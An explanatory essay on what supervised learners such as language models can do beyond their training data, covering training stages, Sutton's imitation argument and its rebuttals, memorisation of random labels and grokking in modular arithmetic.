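# Rote learning and creative reasoning: what supervised learners can do beyond their training data

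## Supervised learning and the training distribution

Supervised learning is a method of machine learning in which a program receives inputs paired with the right outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs come close to the right ones. The pairs can be photographs with the label "cat" or "non-cat", recordings with transcripts, or questions with answers. The goal, as the philosopher Daniel Rothschild notes in *The New Associationism* (2026), is accurate prediction on photographs outside the training set. The language models behind today's chatbots are all first trained this way, so a limit on what supervised learning can produce would matter a good deal.

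### One weight and three examples

A candle 20 centimetres tall burns on a table. After 1, 2 and 3 hours somebody measures how much shorter it has become: 2, 4 and 6 centimetres. The hours are the inputs and the centimetres are the *targets*. The model is a formula with one adjustable number, or *weight*, w:

predicted shortening = w × hours

Training starts from an arbitrary weight, say w = 0, which means predicting that the candle never gets shorter. A *loss function* combines the errors into a single number. A common choice is the mean of the squared errors, here (2² + 4² + 6²) / 3, or about 18.7. *Gradient descent* then computes how the loss would change if w rose a little, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss here is (28/3)(w − 2). With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 0 to 0.93, then to 1.43, then to 1.70. After ten steps, w is 1.996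 and the loss is below 0.0001.

Training a language model follows the same procedure with more weights. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully documented model family from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion weights, arranged in many layers. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope for every weight at once.

The fitted candle formula correctly predicts that the candle is 5 centimetres shorter after 2.5 hours, a time that is not among the examples. A stored list of the three measurements would fit the examples just as well but give no prediction for 2.5 hours. However, the formula also predicts that the candle is 30 centimetres shorter after 15 hours, which is impossible because the candle is only 20 centimetres long, and the loss does not reflect this error.

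### Predicting the next word

For a language model, the input is some text and the target is whatever comes next. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat" yields five training pairs: "The" with the target "cat", "The cat" with the target "sat", and so on. Nobody has to label the text, because the targets are already in it. Rothschild counts this as supervised learning "in the straightforward sense".

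Many texts call the same procedure self-supervised, including the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026). Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, regards such terms as little more than brand names and points out that a standard textbook definition of supervised learning already covers targets collected automatically. The disagreement is about terminology, since under either name the model produces an output, the loss compares it with a given target, and gradient descent updates the weights.

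The output is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary (about 250,000 tokens in the larger K2-Horizon models). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. This loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole body of text.

This loss pushes the model towards the frequencies in the training data. Suppose that in the training text the words "The soup was" continue with "hot" in 60 cases out of 100, with "cold" in 30 and with "salty" in 10. The average loss is then smallest when the model gives these words the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards the best continuation only where the people who wrote the text mostly chose it.

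To produce text, a program must pick one token from the list, add it to the input and run the model again. If it always takes the most probable token, the soup is hot every time. If it *samples*, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, the soup is salty about once in ten runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that, after its first training, a model can predict the most likely next word. This is a fair simplification, but sampled text can also include less likely words.

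Sampling also makes it easy to produce new wording. With ten plausible tokens at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible passages, millions of times the number of tokens in any training corpus, so most of them have never been written before. We therefore learn little from the fact that a passage is new. It is harder to determine whether the passage is good, and whether that is due to anything other than luck.

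### Where the examples come from

The *training distribution* describes how likely different inputs and targets are to occur in the data a model learns from. For the candle, it covers burning times between one and three hours. Nobody can write it down for a large model, though developers publish outlines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio. The sources include web pages that OpenAI's crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, examples of office work that professionals wrote for training, and text generated by the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

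This distribution now includes text that software generated or rewrote, as well as text that people wrote. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon corpus are synthetic in this sense, so a model that imitates the corpus may be imitating other models. The K2 Team also chose the mix of sources by predicting which mix would give the best benchmark scores, so the training distribution is partly a design decision.

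Developers test how well a model has learned by holding back some examples as a *test set* and measuring the model's errors on them. The standard theory assumes that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose this is true, and the m test examples played no part in training or selecting the model. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true error rate on that distribution by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²), whatever the model. For example, if a model gets 90% of 1,000 test questions right, its true success rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of 90%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points.

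The guarantee covers only average performance on one distribution. A model can fail on every input of a rare kind that makes up one input in a hundred and still score 99%. The guarantee also does not extend to other distributions. The candle formula looks perfect when tested at 1.5, 2.2 and 2.9 hours, but these tests do not reveal its absurd answer at 15 hours. Similarly, people recognise faces much less well upside down, and Hernandez-Garcia's explanation is that they are not used to seeing them that way.

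The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution often fails in practice, sometimes by design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes tests that OpenAI built around cases where its existing models were still giving poor answers. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use. In another set of tests, where attackers try to talk the model into giving dangerous help, half the prompts came from an attacking program whose output OpenAI had kept out of training. A good result on such prompts is better evidence about unfamiliar inputs than a good result on data like the training set, but only about inputs of roughly that kind.

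If the test questions were in the training data, as they may be with old public benchmarks, a high score may only show that the model stored the answers. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 on some biological design tasks whose sequences and objectives were unpublished, which rules out this explanation about as well as any method can.

### How developers make a current model

Few systems in wide use today learned only from given targets. The table shows the usual stages, in the usual order.

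| Stage | What moves the weights | Supervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in a very large body of text | Yes |
| Mid-training (not always a separate stage) | The next token in a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Sample answers that people or other models wrote | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own attempts | No |
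| Use, with chain of thought, tools and a harness | Nothing: the weights stay fixed | No training takes place |

**Pretraining** takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger model in its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. After pretraining alone, and with a few worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 92.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of those in MATH, a harder set. Both sets have been public since 2021, so it is hard to rule out that some of the problems were in the training data. Even so, these scores are high for a model that has never received a reward. Mid-training continues in the same way on better material. In K2-Horizon, it used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code.

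**Supervised fine-tuning** uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, on far fewer examples. The input is a request, and the model learns to predict a good response token by token. A pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, as web text often does, but fine-tuning makes an answer the likely continuation.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model learns from scores on its own attempts. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", fine-tuning would give the model a finished solution and train it to make that solution more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes, say, eight solutions itself. If a checking program finds that three of them end in 408, the update makes those three more probable and the other five less probable. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, works this way, comparing each attempt with the others in its group. When no program can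 check the answers, developers often ask people to compare pairs of them, train a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the scores. Training the reward model is itself supervised learning, so the two methods overlap more than the table suggests. Rothschild uses "supervised learning" more broadly, for nearly all learning from corrective feedback. That usage would leave almost no separate question about what supervised learners can do, so the dispute needs the narrower one.

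The order of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning varies. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two rounds of fine-tuning followed by several of reinforcement learning. The K2 Team reversed this order for their largest model. They trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged the weights, and then fine-tuned the result. DeepSeek also trained specialists, each by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, but combined them through *distillation*. In this method, a single student model generates its own texts, and training moves its probability for each token towards the specialists' probabilities. The student is trained on given targets, as in supervised learning, but these targets reflect the specialists' reinforcement learning. Synthetic pretraining text also carries the effects of reward if a reward-trained model generated it. A model may therefore learn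 from these effects without ever receiving a reward itself.

Reward training became standard only in the past few years. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces it from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to follow instructions, to OpenAI's o1 (2024), which showed that training a model to reason for longer raised its scores in mathematics and programming. Leading image generators also use it. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports on such systems, and all ten include reinforcement learning.

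**In use**, the model's weights no longer change. A reasoning model writes a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers; OpenAI trains its models to do this by reinforcement learning. The model can also call a tool, for example to search the web or run a program, and it receives the result as further input. The software that carries out these calls, stores notes and starts new attempts is called the *harness*. According to Anthropic's page on *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of copies working on parts of the job. A model in such a harness can try one approach, get the result and try another if the first failed, which it can't do in a single pass from prompt to answer.

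For most commercial models, outsiders cannot tell how much each training stage contributed to a given skill. In its account of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says little about the later stages except that the model "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". The term "training data" can also mislead, since Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning.

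A claim about supervised learners therefore does not automatically apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a similar distinction. He argues that learning from examples can only yield imitation, but The Decoder reports in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* that he exempts from this claim systems that evaluate their own output as they run, such as the programming tool Claude Code.

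Two questions remain. The first is whether training on examples alone can produce good ideas that the examples do not contain, or only repetition and random variation. The second is what today's systems can do, now that developers have added reward, search and tools to that training. People often answer one question with evidence about the other.

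## The argument that a supervised learner can only imitate

Sutton made his case in a 2026 talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery". According to The Decoder, he illustrated it with an old researchers' joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes much of generative AI. A model that learns from a huge number of examples produces outputs that resemble them, and the good outputs usually get their quality from the texts or images the model learned from. To produce something really new, the model has to go beyond that material, and it has no way to evaluate whether the result is useful. For factual questions, people call such results hallucinations.

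Sutton does not conclude that the models are useless. Nobody wants new facts in a summary, and an imitation can be worth having because it is faster or cheaper than the original. His complaint is about science, which aims to discover things nobody knows yet.

In its strictest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Whatever is good in a supervised learner's output comes from its examples.
2. Whatever is new in the output comes from random sampling.
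3. Random novelty becomes discovery only if something evaluates it and keeps the best.
4. Supervised learning supplies no evaluation.

The conclusion is that a supervised learner's output is never both new and good. Sutton is more careful. He says "usually" about the first premise and mostly stresses that a model cannot tell which of its new ideas are good. But the strict version is easier to test, and it is popular. The blogger Andy Masley regularly sees widely shared posts claiming that AI cannot create new knowledge because it only regurgitates what already exists.

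### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

Sutton describes discovery as a three-step process. Variation produces options, evaluation tests them, and selective retention keeps the ones that work so later attempts can build on them. He finds this process in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, by Barto and Dietterich, gives the example of someone with poor mobile reception who walks around while watching the signal strength. Each reading rates only the current spot and doesn't show where to go next, so the walker has to try several places, including bad ones, and can then remember the best one for the next call. In the supervised version, someone tells the walker where reception is best in a number of example places.

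Retention matters because it lets small successes add up. Opening a lock with four wheels of ten digits each can take 10,000 tries if nothing happens until all four digits are right. If each wheel clicks when it reaches its correct digit, 40 tries are always enough, because a person can leave each wheel in place once it clicks and move on to the next.

The evaluator can be a person, such as a user who picks the best of several generated images. It can also be automatic, testing whether a game ended in checkmate, a proof is formally valid, a program runs correctly, or a simulation gives a high reward. Sutton therefore exempts systems with such a check and credits them with true creativity and discovery. His examples are AlphaGo and AlphaZero (which play board games), AlphaProof (mathematical proofs), GT-Sophy (simulated car racing), Claude Code (programming) and AlphaFold (the shapes of proteins).

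Sutton has held a version of this view since at least 2001, when he argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. His main example was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which checked each possible move by searching through the positions that could follow. Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it scored the last positions with a formula that people had tuned, and it never checked that formula. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did assess and improve its own scoring formula. Systems therefore differ in how much of their own knowledge they can check.

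In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton disagreed, saying that a model does not influence tokens by predicting them, and that without a goal "there's no right thing to say". In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward.

### Lovelace, Turing and Campbell

The oldest form of the argument is from the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do (quoted in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*). Lovelace accepted that it could calculate values nobody had worked out before. She also expected it to influence science indirectly, because arranging formulas for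 the machine would show them in a new light. She was describing a machine that follows written instructions, whereas nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. In Sutton's argument, the examples take the place of the instructions.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies. One was that machines often surprised him, though he expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act on his own part. A better reply is that people tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who learns a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Since learners miss some consequences, merely working them out can be worthwhile. Few people would count as original if learning from others ruled out originality, and Turing also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

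Turing then proposed building a machine that learns like a child. He compared changes to the machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. The experimenter would not have to rely on random mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought requires blind variation and selective retention, which is close to Sutton's formula. Dean Keith Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* notes that psychologists were still arguing about the theory more than half a century later, perhaps because neither side had properly defined "creativity" or "blindness". Simonton describes an idea by three quantities: how likely it was to come up, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker knew in advance about its usefulness.

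Barto and Dietterich explain that a step is "blind" in Campbell's theory if nobody can work out its consequences from current knowledge. Such a step can still draw on a great deal of knowledge, and it need not be random, since a deterministic procedure can take one. So one can accept Campbell's theory and still reject the second premise, that whatever is new comes from random sampling.

### Premise 1: what is good comes from the examples

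Imitators can do better than the people they imitate if those people make different mistakes. Suppose three judges independently answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

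A model trained on the three judges' answers is right 60% of the time, like the judges, if it samples answers in the proportions found in the data. If it always gives the most common answer, it is right 64.8% of the time. Taking the most common answer only helps if the judges are more often right than wrong and err on different questions. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35.2% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right no more often than a single judge.

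In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in chess. They trained three small language models, with 50 million weights each, to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The training data did not include pictures of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The three models learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

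At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players' mistakes vary less and so cancel out less. They did find less variety among the moves in the higher-rated games, although they could measure this only in positions that came up often.

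Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to 40.0%. In some positions the gain was more than 5 points. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Other weak players blunder in different positions, so the most common move in a given position is often sound.

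Zhang and colleagues also proved that low temperature is essential in the simplest setting, where k experts all face the same situations equally often. A model that has learned perfectly then reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour. If R is the average score, the model's score under ordinary sampling is

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k,

and an average cannot be higher than the best of its members.

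The proof no longer applies if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. If 95% of the text on each subject comes from the person who knows it, a model that samples from that text scores 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%, even at ordinary temperature.

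In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, so that earlier training could not help the model. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts agreed on the right answer more often than on any one wrong answer. In a second test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model was almost always right when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own fields.

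These results refute the premise if it means that a supervised learner can be no better than the best person it learned from. However, Sutton could reply that the good moves and the correct facts were already in the data, and that the model only filtered out the errors. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, writing that their experiment offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not.

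That reply is not quite right even for chess. After about move 15, nearly every position is unique to its game, so there are no stored votes to count. To benefit from other players' moves, the model has to treat similar positions alike, which requires something more general than a list of games. The word "comes" in the premise can mean either that a good output is present in some example or that the model derived it from many examples together. Nearly everything a supervised learner gets right comes from its examples in the second sense, just as a theorem comes from its axioms, but a theorem can still be new. The conclusion that nothing good is new follows only if good outputs are already present in the examples.

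### Premise 2: what is new comes from random sampling

A model can produce something new without any randomness. The candle formula always gives 5 centimetres for 2.5 hours, which is correct and was not in the data. Similarly, the chess models played best when the researchers removed almost all randomness, and most of the positions they faced appeared in no training game. Sutton could fairly call these novelties trivial, but he would then have to say how much novelty counts, and he could no longer defend the premise by pointing only to how the models work.

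Combining known facts is a harder case. If one person knows where Anna was born and another knows who the mayor of that town is, neither can name the mayor of Anna's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on separate facts known by many simulated experts, along with 80,000 combinations of two facts that a single expert knew. They then asked the model questions that needed facts from two different experts.

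The model answered 34% of these correctly. The best simple guessing method, which relies on direct links between names or on the most frequent answer of the right type, got 20%. Rewording the facts in several ways during training raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step first (the town, in the example above), it got more than 60%. These scores are unimpressive for a model that could recall nearly all the separate facts, but the gap between 34% and 20% means that the model produced correct answers that no expert had written and that simple guessing does not explain.

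Masley makes the same point with a sillier example. He asked Anthropic's model Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would cost as much as renovating Washington's Union Station, and got an answer of about half a billion, with sources. Probably nobody had known this before. Claude is not a purely supervised learner, so the example alone proves little about such learners, but Masley adds that two web searches and a division would have produced the answer. Producing new knowledge therefore does not require reward training, or even AI. He concedes that new concepts may be different, and finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if its training data contained no hint of them.

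The machine-learning researcher François Fleuret objects that the distribution of text a language model imitates includes writing by people who had new ideas. Many texts in a training corpus were original when they were written, and some report major discoveries. A perfect imitator of their authors would also have to imitate how they got from a problem to an idea. Given an unsolved problem, it would sometimes continue the text as a person with a new idea would.

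Sutton's answers to Patel suggest how he would respond. Patel argued that a model could hardly reproduce trillions of tokens of human text without some understanding of the world. Sutton replied that language models only mimic people, who do have a model of the world. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

In practice, training may also not get close to the perfect imitator. Published texts tend to leave out the failed attempts that came before an idea. The loss is also averaged over all tokens, and only a tiny share of them express a new idea, so a model can reach a low loss while predicting those tokens badly. These reasons concern how well models imitate in practice, and do not establish that imitation can produce novelty only at random.

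### Premise 3: novelty needs an evaluator to become discovery

Sutton says of a new idea that "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost". This plausibly describes discovery, but a correct proof is correct even if nobody has checked it. The premise therefore supports Sutton's more careful claim that a model without an evaluator cannot find its good ideas among the bad ones, but it does not help to show that a model's output is never new and good.

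How much an evaluator helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose one in a thousand attempts at a problem is new and good. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a reliable evaluator will find it. Without the evaluator, a good attempt would go unnoticed among hundreds of bad ones. But if better training raised the success rate to one in two, a user who read a single answer would get a good one half the time, and the evaluator would add much less.

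The premise also leaves open who or what evaluates the attempts. If a mathematician reads the thousand attempts and spots the good one, the model and the mathematician have made the discovery together. Sutton accepts people as evaluators, but he wants a system that can do all three steps alone.

### Premise 4: supervised learning supplies no evaluation

Taken literally, this is false, because the loss is an evaluation. Barto and Dietterich point out that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by treating a smaller loss as a larger reward. The reverse is generally impossible. Supervised training also has some variation, since a network starts from random weights, although Sutton objects that this variation comes almost entirely at the beginning.

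Sutton's point is better put as a claim about new outputs. A supervised loss compares an output with a given target, and a really new idea has no such target. But a supervised learner may be able to use examples of good and bad outputs to estimate how good a new one is. Reward models already do this by training on people's preferences. The question is whether such an estimate counts as evaluation.

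AlphaFold, which is on Sutton's own list of discoverers, is the best test case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and determining one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, using proteins whose shapes other researchers had already determined.

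In a 2020 competition to predict unpublished protein shapes, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4). The next best method's was 2.8. On 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relatives in it, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms, so most of these predictions were both new and accurate.

Sutton's side can reasonably answer that the final version of AlphaFold had more than ordinary supervised training. Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 further sequences, kept only the predictions with high confidence, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the known shapes. This procedure looks a lot like variation, evaluation and selective retention, and it improved accuracy considerably. AlphaFold also evaluates its own output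 while in use, as Sutton requires, by estimating the reliability of each part of its prediction. Across 10,795 chains, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.76.

This answer has two problems. First, according to Jumper and colleagues, the network already reached high accuracy "using only supervised learning" on the known shapes, so the extra round improved an existing ability. Second, AlphaFold also learned to estimate its own reliability from known shapes, without testing its predictions in a laboratory. If this estimate counts as evaluation, supervised learning can supply evaluation, and the fourth premise is false. Otherwise, AlphaFold has no evaluator of the required kind and should not be on the list.

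Sutton's best option is probably to take AlphaFold off the list. He could say that predicting a protein's shape is a hard but well-defined task, that people chose the task, and that they built much of their knowledge of physics and biology into the network. On this view AlphaFold is a very good instrument, and its users make the discoveries. This position is defensible, but it changes the original claim. Sutton would be accepting that a supervised learner can correctly answer questions nobody had answered, and claiming only that it falls short of some more demanding kind of novelty.

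### Definitions and experiments

The third premise is mostly a definition. If "discovery" means finding something and recognising its value, then it requires an evaluator, and no experiment could show otherwise. The fourth is also partly a definition, because a system that learns only from given targets, without reward or search, doesn't learn by testing its own new ideas. Whether it can still judge those ideas well is a factual question, and the answer may be different for proteins, whose shapes can be measured, than for scientific theories, which have no test that simple.

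The first two premises, about what training produces, are false in their strict form. We need experiments to find out how far a supervised learner can go beyond its examples and how often its output there is good. Both depend first on whether training gives the learner rules that also work on new cases or only a large store of answers.

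## Memorising examples and learning rules

*Rote learning*, or memorising, means storing the answers to particular examples without any rule that gives answers to others. The written list of three candle measurements is a tiny case. If the training examples are the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), a pure rote learner computes

f(x) = yᵢ if x is identical to a stored xᵢ, and otherwise a blank or a guess.

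This learner makes no mistakes on its training data but does no better than chance on anything else. It also needs more storage for each example, whereas the candle formula takes up the same space no matter how many measurements it covers.

### Samuel's checkers program

Researchers have compared the two kinds of learning since the 1950s. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Arthur Samuel, 1959) described a program that could learn in either way. The program chose each move by looking a few moves ahead, scoring the positions it could reach, and working backwards, assuming the opponent would always make the most damaging reply.

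In the rote-learning version, the program saved the positions that came up in play, along with their scores from this search. If a later three-move search ended in a stored position, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead, because the stored score already came from a three-move search. To save space, the program discarded positions it had not used for a long time.

With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a much better middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions, or over a million. Every game starts from the same position and most end with few pieces on the board, so positions recur far more often in openings and endings than in middle games.

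The generalising version scored a position with a weighted sum of 16 features, drawn from a list of 38. It adjusted the weights to bring this immediate score closer to the score it got by looking ahead. Because it stored no positions, it needed the same amount of memory however long it played. After 28 practice games it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It played the middle game well but the opening weakly, and it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

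Neither version was strictly a supervised learner, because the scores came from the program's own search. But the trouble with the middle game affects any rote learner that encounters more situations than it can store.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation purely by rote. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the person's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

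The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this and argues that the machine falls short in its linguistic behaviour instead.

Block also considered the objection that nobody could build the table. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and a conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work. For a real system, though, the size of the table needed can rule out that the system uses one, without anyone inspecting its internals.

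Arithmetic is the clearest example of a task where memorising whole examples isn't enough. There are 10¹⁰ strings of ten digits (counting those that start with zero), and so 10²⁰ ordered pairs to add. Even if each of DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens had been a different complete sum, the data would have covered about one pair in three million. A model that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers without a calculator therefore can't be looking up whole sums.

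The model could still be using a smaller table. Schoolchildren memorise the 100 sums of two single digits and combine them with a procedure for carrying. This combination counts as a rule in the sense used here because it gives answers for pairs of numbers the child has never been shown. The counting argument therefore excludes only a table of complete answers. It doesn't establish which rule a model uses or how far that rule can be trusted.

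### Networks that fit random labels

Neural networks have ample capacity to memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A photograph of a frog might now be labelled "truck", and nothing learned from these labels could help with new photographs. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the random labels, with the same settings as for the real ones.

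| Network | Test accuracy after training on real labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Chance accuracy is 10%, so the networks trained on random labels had memorised nearly all their training examples without learning anything that generalised to new ones. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

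All three networks in the table memorise almost equally well, but on real labels their test accuracy ranges from 50% to 86%. A network's ability to memorise its training data is therefore very weak evidence of how well it will generalise. It also doesn't show that the network memorised the real labels, even though it fitted those perfectly too.

The result was awkward for learning theory. One classical measure of a family of models, Rademacher complexity, gives each of n training inputs a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and asks how well the best model h in the family can match them:

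R = average over random labels of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ).

If the family can match any labels, every product σᵢh(xᵢ) can be 1, so R = 1. The theory guarantees similar accuracy on training and test data only when R is small, and at R = 1 it puts no limit on test error. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the experiment is consistent with deep networks generalising, but it shows that the architecture alone can't explain why they do and that an explanation must also involve things like the size of the weights, the data or the training algorithm.

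This is probably partly because gradient descent learns shared patterns faster than isolated facts. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes several such results. If thousands of photographs of cats are correctly labelled, each one pushes the weights towards features that cats have in common, and the pushes add up. If a photograph has a random label, only that photograph pushes the weights towards fitting it.

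Training on random labels can teach a network something useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were trained on random labels and then on new photographs. The earlier training helped in some conditions and hurt in others, so a network that has memorised its training set is not quite equivalent to a stored list of examples.

### Grokking

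Sometimes the same network memorises its examples first and learns a rule much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small language models to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic operations. The arithmetic was modular, which means that numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The model received every number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

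Power and colleagues trained a model on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted those examples within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". It didn't happen for the operation x³ + xy² + y, where the model only memorised its examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

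Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. The network added numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the others right too. A lookup table could not do this, because even one that used the same entry for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 would cover only about 30% of the unseen pairs.

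The network adds two numbers by representing each as an angle on a circle, combining the angles, and finding the number at the resulting angle. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. At frequency 14, every increase of 1 turns the angle by 14 × 360/113, or about 44.6 degrees.

Take 100 + 50. The ordinary sum is 150, so the answer after wrapping around is 150 − 113 = 37. At frequency 14, leaving out full turns, the number 100 has the angle A = 140.2° and the number 50 has the angle B = 70.1°. The network's first layer supplies the cosine and sine of each angle:

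cos A = −0.768, sin A = 0.640, cos B = 0.341, sin B = 0.940.

The middle of the network combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.262 − 0.602 = −0.864

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.218 − 0.722 = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°. The last layer then gives every possible answer c, with its own angle C, the score

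cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The score is highest, at 1, when C equals A + B. The angle of 37 is 210.3°, so 37 scores 1. But 45 is at 207.1° and scores 0.998, almost as high, which is why the network needs several frequencies. At frequency 35, the wrong answer 45 is almost on the opposite side of the circle and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the total is 5 for 37 and about 1.4 for 45.

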